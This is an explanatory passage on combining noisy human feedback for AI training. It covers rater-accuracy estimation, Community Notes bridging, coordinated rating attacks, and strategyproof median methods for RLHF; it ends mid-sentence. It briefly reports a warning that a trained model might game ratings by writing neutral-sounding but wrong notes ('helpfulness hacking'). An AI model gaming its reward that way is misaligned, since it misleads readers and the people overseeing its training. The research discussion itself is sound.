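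The method is easiest to follow if we first assume that the raters' accuracy is known. Suppose correct and faulty spreadsheets are equally common, Ann judges them correctly 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ann approves a sheet and the other two reject it. Ann's approval alone would make the odds 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, that the sheet is correct. Ben's and Carl's rejections would each make the odds 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, that it is faulty, which multiply to 2.25 to 1. Combining all three judgments gives odds of 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the sheet is correct. That is a probability of 80%, even though a majority vote would reject the sheet.

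*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the general rule, which is to pick the most probable answer given each rater's accuracy. Five raters like Ben could not outweigh Ann, since their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, but six could. Someone who answers at random has odds of 1 and makes no difference. A troll who is wrong 80% of the time has odds of 1 to 4, so the troll's approval is evidence that the sheet is faulty, and the troll is as informative as an honest rater who is right 80% of the time.

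In practice nobody knows these accuracies, but they affect how often people agree. Ann and Ben agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), which adds up to 58%. Ben and Carl agree only 52% of the time. Ann stands out because the other two agree with her more often than with each other. For any two raters with accuracies a and b,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

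The left side is 0.16 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Carl, and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. We can use these values to calculate Ann's accuracy without knowing which sheets were correct: (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

With many raters and gaps in the data, a computer reaches the estimates by repetition. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to combine people's labels for video clips, lists the steps:

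1. Guess the correct answer for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the better raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

If the first guess is a majority vote, Ann appears to be right 82% of the time and the others 76%, so Ben and Carl together still outweigh her. But the method treats each answer as a probability instead of a final verdict, and in this example Ann's answer becomes more probable than theirs on about the sixth pass. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

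The method needs people to judge the same items. BlenderBot 3's users each rated their own conversations, so Ju and colleagues compared those ratings with a model's predictions instead.

### When agreement misleads

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose Carl stops opening the sheets and copies Ben. They now agree every time, and each still agrees with Ann 58% of the time. The formula then gives Ben and Carl an accuracy of 100% and Ann 58%, so the best rater looks like the worst. Torrance (1994), in a thesis on evaluating medical tests, also found that when some observers' errors depend on each other, such methods usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate everyone else's.

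The method also fails when most people make the same mistake. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 60% and 60%, so we cannot tell from the data which set is true. The usual response is to assume that people are right more often than not. The error guarantee in *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data, likewise requires an average accuracy above one half. If the spreadsheet agent skips hidden rows and nearly everyone approves its totals, the one accountant who checks those rows will look like an unreliable rater.

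### Paid raters who use AI

Companies often use paid raters to correct for faults in ordinary users' feedback, as Meta did, but some of those raters now let AI do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, describes interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. All three said reviewers are not allowed to use AI, and two said people had been fired for it. One contractor admitted using AI and showed what appeared to be a dismissal letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

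According to an internal document, AI detectors are unreliable, so staff who check contractors' work should instead judge the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Cox's evidence comes from documents and anonymous interviews, so it does not show how common the practice is.

AI use can create the same problem as Carl's copying. If twenty raters put the same question to the same chatbot, they will tend to agree, and a method based on agreement will wrongly rank them as the best raters. Using different chatbots would help only partly, because language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found this overlap, and *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 AI judges, made from different models and instructions, were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family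 of models and 0.34 between families.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This sabotage is easier to detect than AI use if other people judge the same answers, because the saboteur disagrees with them. Someone who picks at random half the time and picks the worse of two answers the other half is right only 25% of the time.

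Mixing in questions with known answers also catches such people. Ju and colleagues did this with their crowdworkers and deleted the work of anyone who failed. But a rater who uses a good chatbot might pass.

### Inferring care from two unequal models

A company cannot plant test questions among the requests that users write themselves. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger. Careful users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones choose at random. In their formula,

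chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which the stronger model gives the better answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a user who picks at random to 1 for a perfectly careful one. If μ is 74%, a careful user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it in about 27. A procedure like Dawid and Skene's estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, without using the text of the answers.

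Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, removed the 20% who seemed least attentive, and trained a model on the remaining choices. In the four main comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by one to six points. Another test varied the gap between the two models that wrote the answers.

| Share the stronger model deserves to win | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filtered | Win rate if true attentiveness were known |
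|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

If the two models are equally good, careful and careless users both choose each model half the time, so the filter can't tell them apart. The filter also needs many choices from each person. After five comparisons, the careful user above would have picked the stronger model about four times and the careless one about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

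The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes: careful choices came from a reward model and careless ones from coin tosses. Real people differ in more ways. In the version Cai and Li tested, all careful users favour the stronger model equally often, so someone who sincerely prefers short answers, and chooses the weaker model because it writes them, would look careless.

### Polite users and scarce lessons

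A user can mislead a model without being careless or hostile. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, customers politely accepted many failures. Kongsilp also ran a simulated online shop in which users did know whether the agent had bought the right product. A small model attempted 30 purchases a day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed successful. When it learned from the true outcomes, its score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

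When the same model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, it peaked at 57 on day 4 and fell to 19 by day 14. Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to interpret the users' reactions. One version took remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. The agent had learned from one to three such failures, and it nearly stopped buying anything.

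An improved version first checked whether the user had clearly judged the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of cases where the user complained politely or gave up as successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 the agent reached with true outcomes.

Those four runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were sound. The filter was so strict that the agent missed nearly 90% of its own successes and learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when it knew the true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, because in an earlier experiment most runs that learned from even fewer kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the agent to two true successes a day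 would help show whether it did.

### What a filter throws away

Every filter also removes good feedback. In tests by Ju and colleagues, the best filter against trolls who reversed labels caught 83% of the wrong labels, but 46% of the labels it removed were correct. With 200 labels, 80 of them wrong, it would discard about 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones. The share of wrong labels would fall from 40% to about 18%, but only 77 labels would be left. Losing that many correct labels is worthwhile when half the users are trolls, but not when nearly everyone is honest. With only honest users, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

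The loss is worse when it falls on one group. Suppose 100 employees judge charts that the spreadsheet agent has drawn in red and green. Ninety find the charts clear, but ten colour-blind employees reject them because they cannot tell the bars apart. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each chart has one correct rating, so it estimates that the ten are almost always wrong. It then treats a rejection from any of them as evidence that the chart is good. This is a mistake because a chart's readability depends on the reader, though it would be right for a question with one correct answer, such as whether the totals add up.

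A team can reduce this risk by estimating each rater's accuracy separately for each kind of question, so that unusual opinions about charts don't lower someone's weight on formulas. It can also check whether the people who disagree with the majority agree with each other. Careless raters contradict each other as often as they contradict everyone else, while the ten colour-blind employees reject the same charts. Sybil accounts would also agree with each other, so the team still has to check who the dissenters are and look at some of the charts they rejected.

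## Community Notes: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Dawid and Skene's method would treat the ten colour-blind employees as bad raters because they keep disagreeing with the majority. The social network X, formerly Twitter, treats a lasting split like this as a difference in viewpoint when it decides which Community Notes to show. A Community Note is a short text in which a volunteer corrects someone's post or adds context. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. It appears under the post for everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This approach is called bridging-based aggregation.

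Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

### The formula

The program converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

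Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful whatever they contain. A viewpoint is a position on a line that runs through zero. The product of the rater's and the note's positions raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The program calculates these positions from the ratings alone, without data on which party a rater supports, so people who like the same notes end up close together.

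Only the quality term counts towards publication. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note with a quality of at least 0.4 appears on the site, and one below −0.05 is labelled "Not Helpful". Notes in between wait for more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the code from June 2025, describes a second condition: the note's own viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

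To fit the formula, the program adjusts all the values together, over and over, to make one total as small as possible:

total = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squares of the mean, leniencies and qualities) + 0.03 × (sum of squares of the viewpoints)

The last two parts are penalties on large values. Raising a note's quality from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.0375, to the total, while raising its viewpoint by the same amount adds only 0.0075. The program therefore explains the ratings by viewpoint wherever it can, and credits a note with quality only when viewpoints can't explain its support.

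The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give a simplified formula for this:

quality = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 5 and every adjusted rating is 0.6, the note's quality rises with the number of ratings alone, from 0.3 after five ratings to 0.4 after ten and 0.55 after fifty.

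### Two notes with 90% approval

The effect of the viewpoint term is easiest to see without the penalties. Suppose the raters are all equally lenient and belong to two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| Note | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Overall approval | Estimate midway between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 50% |
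| B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

For each note, the program in effect draws a straight line from one camp's approval to the other's and takes its value at the midpoint, where the viewpoint is zero. Note A's line runs from 0% to 100%, so its midpoint is 50%. Note B's line is flat at 90%.

The midway figure is the overall mean plus the note's quality. Truong and colleagues found a mean of 0.17 when they ran the program on X's data. Subtracting that mean from the midway figures leaves a quality of 0.33 for A and 0.73 for B, so only B would pass the threshold of 0.4. The comparison is rough because the real program would also apply the penalties.

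The two people in the second camp have a lot of influence over note A. If one of them changed their mind, the estimate would rise from 50% to 75%. If one of the 18 supporters changed their mind, it would fall by less than three percentage points. This rule prevents a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it also lets a few people from the small camp block a note.

### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

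The notes that appear seem to be mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but outside researchers did both studies. Accuracy may be lower for notes on breaking news, which can't draw on a large scientific literature as notes on vaccines can.

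Speed matters because most posts spread quickly and then fade. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note reduces reposts by about 50% if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports an average of 14 days in 2025 from another study, down from more than 100 days in 2022. The studies probably measured the delay differently. When X rebuilt its scoring system in October 2024, it said that a note could, in the best case, appear less than 20 minutes after the post, according to Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’*.

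Most notes never appear. Only 8.3% of those submitted up to January 2025 reached helpful status. Many of the rest may not have been good enough to show, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Notes stay hidden partly because raters disagree and partly because too few people rate them. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

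Displayed notes can also disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status. Once a note was public, raters with views like the author's gave it more support, while those with different views gave it more negative ratings. A note that won support from both sides among its first few raters could then lose it as more people rated the note.

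### How a small group can block notes

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes of known quality and 10,750 raters, then ran X's program on the resulting 1.8 million ratings. Even when the raters were honest and unpolarised, the program failed to publish at least 30% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%, which suggests that missing ratings cause much of the error.

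The researchers then added a coordinated group that marked down helpful notes from one side and rated everything else honestly. When the group made up 20% of raters, the program published none of the helpful notes from that side, while the other side's notes were unaffected. In the worst combination of polarised raters and selective rating, a group of 5% of raters suppressed 90% of the targeted notes. The simulated raters followed the program's own assumptions about how people judge notes, so the problem could be better or worse with real raters.

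Five per cent of all raters on X would be about 30,000 people. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts about 605,000 people who rated or wrote a note in a month. But an attacker who wants to block one note needs to influence only the people who rate that note. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes reruns of X's program with different sets of raters, in which a note's visibility often depended on a few dozen very active users.

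People have tried this on the real site. CJR, a magazine about journalism, describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the subscribers caused the change but doesn't prove it, because notes often lose their status without a campaign.

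### X's safeguards and their side effects

X has several defences against bad raters. A new rater's votes don't count until they have rated at least ten notes, according to X's *Contributor scores*. The program also removes raters whose judgements match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well until about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note. Beyond that point, their ratings changed the final outcomes, so their judgements matched those outcomes and the filter kept them.

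Community Notes also delays every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, and for up to 180 if a separate model predicts that it will lose its status. Since March 2025 this model has also looked for sudden bursts of ratings. The delay gives slower raters time to balance an early rush, but the post keeps spreading without a note in the meantime. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a higher threshold for notes tagged "Incorrect" by raters who would not normally be expected to use that tag. This can help stop a false note that pleases both camps, provided some raters notice the error. Social Champ's *X Adds Powerful New Tools to Stop Community Note Abuse* reports that X also planned to count coordinated votes as one person's, which requires detecting the coordination first.

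Goyal and colleagues point to a weakness in the formula: after accounting for viewpoints, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's estimated quality, even those who vote at random. They weighted each rater by how closely that person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes once viewpoint is removed. In a test on 45 million real ratings, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. But they measured accuracy by comparing each version's estimates with its own later ones, so a version that settled quickly on wrong answers would also have scored well. When they replaced some people's ratings with random, partisan or always-positive ones, those raters ended up with about half the weight of honest raters. They do not claim that the method would stop attackers who adapt to it.

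Rewarding people for matching the outcome can also make them less honest. In September 2022, X introduced a score that rises when a rater agrees with a note's final status and falls when they disagree. New members need a minimum score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after this change, the share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and helpful ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

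If minority raters have begun to rate notes as they expect the majority to, the program may count agreement between camps where none exists. Elon Musk bought Twitter the month after the new score was introduced, and the program then grew rapidly, so the score may not explain the whole change. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this by showing that existing members shifted more than newcomers did.

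### Training AI on the ratings

In June 2025, a group of researchers and X staff proposed using the ratings to train AI models that write notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. People would still do all the rating that decides which notes appear. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on scientific citations.)

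Li and colleagues suggest a reward model that predicts how several different kinds of rater would judge a draft note, instead of predicting one score for each answer. The system would then estimate the note's quality term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. Draft 1 of a note would get an average rating of 1.0 from the larger camp and 0.2 from the smaller one, while draft 2 would get 0.8 and 0.7. A reward based on the average rater favours draft 1, by 0.84 to 0.78. A reward based on a rater midway between the camps favours draft 2, by 0.75 to 0.60, so training on it would favour the note that both camps accept.

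Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some drafts for a new style or a different line of research, in addition to their predicted score. They also warn that too many AI notes could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them or discourage people from writing their own.

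### What AI note writers have done since

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, but its first 50 notes must pass automatic checks before raters see its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500.

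The largest of them, the Community Writer, comes from the team that runs Community Notes. It uses people's ratings at several stages:

1. A model trained on past outcomes picks posts that are likely to get a helpful note.
2. Two language models research the post and write up to three drafts each. One of the two, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares each draft with 100 recent notes that people found helpful and 100 that failed.
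4. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced about 3.8 times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI combined, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so human writers still covered many posts that AI missed.

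These figures don't show how much the training on ratings contributed, because Miller and colleagues did not compare CN Grok with the ordinary model that works beside it. Part of the system's success also comes from choosing promising posts and deleting failures early. They measured success by ratings, not by checking facts, so the results can't rule out helpfulness hacking. Early deletion might also let three hostile raters remove an accurate note before anyone else judges it, though the deletion model counts ratings separately for each side of the line, which should help it recognise a one-sided reaction.

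Control over which notes get written has become concentrated. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six dominant ones. Human raters can approve or reject only the notes that get written, so the design of these systems affects which subjects and languages get notes.

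A proposed note can spread false information even if it is never approved. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never reached the public site, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

X has also begun to use directive feedback. Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which an AI drafts a note when users request one, then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. The system checks whether each new version is a meaningful improvement before replacing the old one.

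### When the rule would suit an agent

A team could use the same rule to decide which proposed changes go into a shared agent. It works best when the same groups of users consistently disagree. Suppose accountants want every spreadsheet to show its workings and sales staff want only the totals. If there are nine accountants for every salesperson, a simple vote would put workings in every spreadsheet. The bridging rule would instead favour changes that both groups like, such as a summary page with the workings behind it. It would also help colour-blind employees. If they repeatedly reject chart designs that everyone else approves, the program can learn to separate the two groups. A design that 90 people like and ten can't read would then score 50% at the midpoint between the groups, instead of the 90% it would get in a simple vote.

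Like Dawid and Skene's method, the program needs people to rate many of the same things, so the team would have to show the same proposals to people from both groups. This may be easier in a firm than on X. If fifty employees each rate every proposed change, the data has no gaps, and the program made the fewest mistakes in simulation when there were no gaps.

A single line may not capture how users differ, though. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But users of a spreadsheet agent may differ by country, job and experience, and these differences may not be correlated. The program would then treat some real disagreements as noise. It would also reject a change that one office needs and the others dislike, such as decimal commas for the Lyon office.

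The rule can also reward bland writing. If an agent writes "the sales team has counted this order twice", sales may rate it poorly even if it is right, whereas "some figures may need checking" annoys nobody. An agent trained on agreement between departments may learn to write the vaguer sentence.

Agreement between camps doesn't help when both make the same mistake. If 95% of accountants and 95% of sales staff approve a total that wrongly leaves out hidden rows, the estimated approval rate midway between the two groups is also 95%. The bridging rule therefore works better for questions on which users' preferences differ than for questions that take expertise to answer correctly.

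## Taking the median of users' preferences to discourage exaggeration

The Community Notes formula treats every rating as sincere, but people may get closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose five people share a spreadsheet agent and must choose how much explanation it adds to each sheet, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they all report honestly, the mean and the median (the middle report in sorted order) are both 4. If the person who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4.

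Exaggeration fails here because the person who wants 6 is already above the middle. Any report above 4 leaves the median where it is, and any report below 4 can only move it further from 6. The median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this property to a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin. It requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves away on either side. Someone who wants either a full explanation or none, and finds half an explanation useless, does not have single-peaked preferences.

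When the number of reports is even, averaging the middle two can reward exaggeration. If four people want 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average of the middle two is 4. If the person who wants 5 reports 7 instead, the middle reports become 3 and 6, and the result moves to 4.5, closer to what that person wants. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes this incentive.

The median protects much less against Sybil accounts. If someone adds five fake accounts to the five honest ones and each fake account reports 10, the middle two reports are 6 and 10, so the median is 8, while the mean is 7. Taking the lower middle report would give 6, but a sixth fake account would raise that to 10. The median limits the influence of each report, but one person can still send many, so it needs the same account checks as a public vote. With 100 honest employees and ten fake accounts, the median moves past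 only five of the honest reports, which changes the result little if most people want about the same thing.

### How preference training rewards misreporting

Most training uses choices between two options, so users can't exaggerate by rating an option 10, but they can still misreport by choosing the option they like less. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary training on the pooled choices of people with different preferences ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

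This happens because the Bradley–Terry model's best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had, so options with more wins get higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

Suppose nine people compare three layouts for a budget sheet. Five rank the summary first and the full workings second, and the other four reverse that order. All nine rank the charts last. The table gives each layout's average share of wins against the other two.

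| Who misreports | Summary | Workings | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| The four who want workings | 56% | 72% | 22% |
| All nine | 56% | 44% | 50% |

The summary wins if everyone chooses honestly. The four who want workings can change this result by choosing the charts whenever they are shown against the summary, and two of them would be enough. If the other five respond by choosing the charts over the workings, the summary wins again, but the charts, which everyone dislikes, come second.

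People may have a good reason to misreport their preferences, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. Training on customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms those who need the money. A student who needs the grant could get more influence by ranking last the answers that compete most closely with the one that mentions it.

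Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that the people behind the data may want different things, but users still have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### What one strategic labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with k labellers, each of whom makes n pairwise choices before training starts. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the agent's behaviour. A strategic labeller chooses as if their weights were different. The aim is to train the agent with the highest average reward under the true weights.

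In one of their examples, two labellers, say Ann and Ben, can get one of two versions of an agent. Suppose Ann cares only about speed and Ben only about explanations. Version A scores 0.5 on both, and version B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on explanations. Ann pretends that explanations annoy her by giving them a weight of −1.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
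| Ben's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ann's reward as she reports it | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ann misreports | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the reported total then switches from A to B, so Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

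The damage can be far greater. Suppose nine labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1/9, and nobody may report a weight above 1. Version A scores 0.98 on accuracy. Version B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on something only Ann wants, and 0.99 on background colour, which nobody cares about. Ann reports a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on everything else. The reported totals are then 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B, so the method chooses B, even though its true total is 0.01.

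Ann's lie works in this example because the nine others have mild preferences, which together weigh no more than the largest claim one person can make. If each had a weight of 1 on accuracy, her lie would achieve nothing. The lie also works only because the system accepts claims about a feature that no honest person cares about, so a team could reduce the risk by leaving such features out.

### The price of making lies useless

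Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible reward, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, that is at most a tenth, however much data they provide.

The proof treats an election as a training problem. Each candidate is an action the agent can take, and each voter is a labeller who gives a reward of 1 to their favourite, just under 1 to their second choice, and almost 0 to the rest. If no labeller can gain by misreporting rewards, then no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking.

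The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule always names one winner, can elect at least three different candidates and never rewards lying, it must always follow the same voter's preferences. Suppose that voter likes X best and Y second, while the other nine like Y best and X least. The rule picks X, for a total reward of about 1, although Y would have given almost 10.

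A rule that only chooses between two fixed candidates can also be strategyproof, but everyone may think both candidates are nearly worthless. Adding chance doesn't help, since a later version of the theorem shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules of these two kinds.

The theorem applies when people may rank the options in any order. It doesn't apply to the median on a single scale because single-peaked preferences rule out many of those orders. For example, someone who wants an explanation level of 2 can't prefer 9 to 5.

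### The pessimistic median, step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to agents with many features. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a person's observed choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that person's choices alone.
2. Mark out the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices. More choices give a narrower range.
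3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy the agent could follow by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three people's weights on explanations are −1, 0.5 and 2, and the system knows them exactly. The mean and the median are both 0.5, so the agent should explain as much as it can. If the first person claims a weight of −5, the mean falls to about −0.8, and an agent that follows it stops explaining, but the median stays at 0.5. The algorithm assumes that the agent can set each feature independently, so the best policy sets each one to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its median weight, and nobody can change that sign in their favour by misreporting.

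With limited data, a small incentive to exaggerate returns. A person with a weight of 0.1 might, by chance, make choices that fit a weight of −0.1, and exaggerating makes the true sign clearer. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore call the method approximately strategyproof, and bound what a labeller can gain from lying:

gain from misreporting ≤ about κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of choices per labeller, and κ is larger when those choices cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the number of choices per labeller halves the bound. The remaining exaggeration should do little harm, because a labeller whose report always serves them at least as well as any other would keeps the true sign of their preference and only overstates its size. This makes the agent less likely to get the sign wrong.

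A second bound limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ about √(d / k) + k × κ* × √(d / n)

The term κ* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. Adding labellers shrinks the first part but increases the second unless each person also makes more choices. If κ* is 1, the two parts are equal when n = k³, where n is the number of choices per labeller and k is the number of labellers. Ten labellers would then make 1,000 choices each, and a hundred would make a million each. The bounds omit constants and may be very loose, so these figures show only how fast the amount of data needed could grow.

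### Where the assumptions fail

Few users would supply that much data. At the rate Nam and colleagues found at Google, 1,000 ratings from one person would take about 167,000 turns of conversation. The choices must also cover every feature that matters. If someone never compares a formal answer with a friendly one, the system can't learn which they prefer. And the system must know who made each choice, so it can't use pooled anonymous ratings.

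Linear rewards are another simplification. An accountant might want workings on long sheets but find them a nuisance on short ones. Developers can add a feature for workings on long sheets, but then the features are no longer independent, because changing the new one also changes how often the agent shows workings.

If the features aren't independent, users can manipulate the median even with perfect data. Suppose versions A and B from the earlier example are the only options. Ann's weights on speed and explanations are now 2 and 0.9, Ben's are 1 and 2, and Carl's are 1 and 0. The medians are 1 and 0.9, which give A a score of 0.95 and B a score of 0.75. Ann prefers B, because her own weights give it 1.5 and give A 1.45. If she claims not to care about explanations, their median weight falls to 0 and A's score drops to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so she gets B.

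The median may also be the wrong target. The term √(d/k) shrinks to zero only if the median preference approaches the average as more people join, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 people in 100 have a weight of −1 on explanations and 40 have a weight of 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is −1, so the agent stops explaining, although the 40 lose more than the 60 gain. Adding more people in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The students who need the Pell Grant would lose in the same way, with no way to show how badly they need it.

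A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but it doesn't help when people have no settled preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators make up their answers on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

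### Counting directions instead of strengths

A paper from August 2026 looks for strategyproof rules by measuring what an agent's answers do to people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each request as a choice between two answers and define:

impact = average of (chance of giving the first answer − ½) × (features of the first − features of the second)

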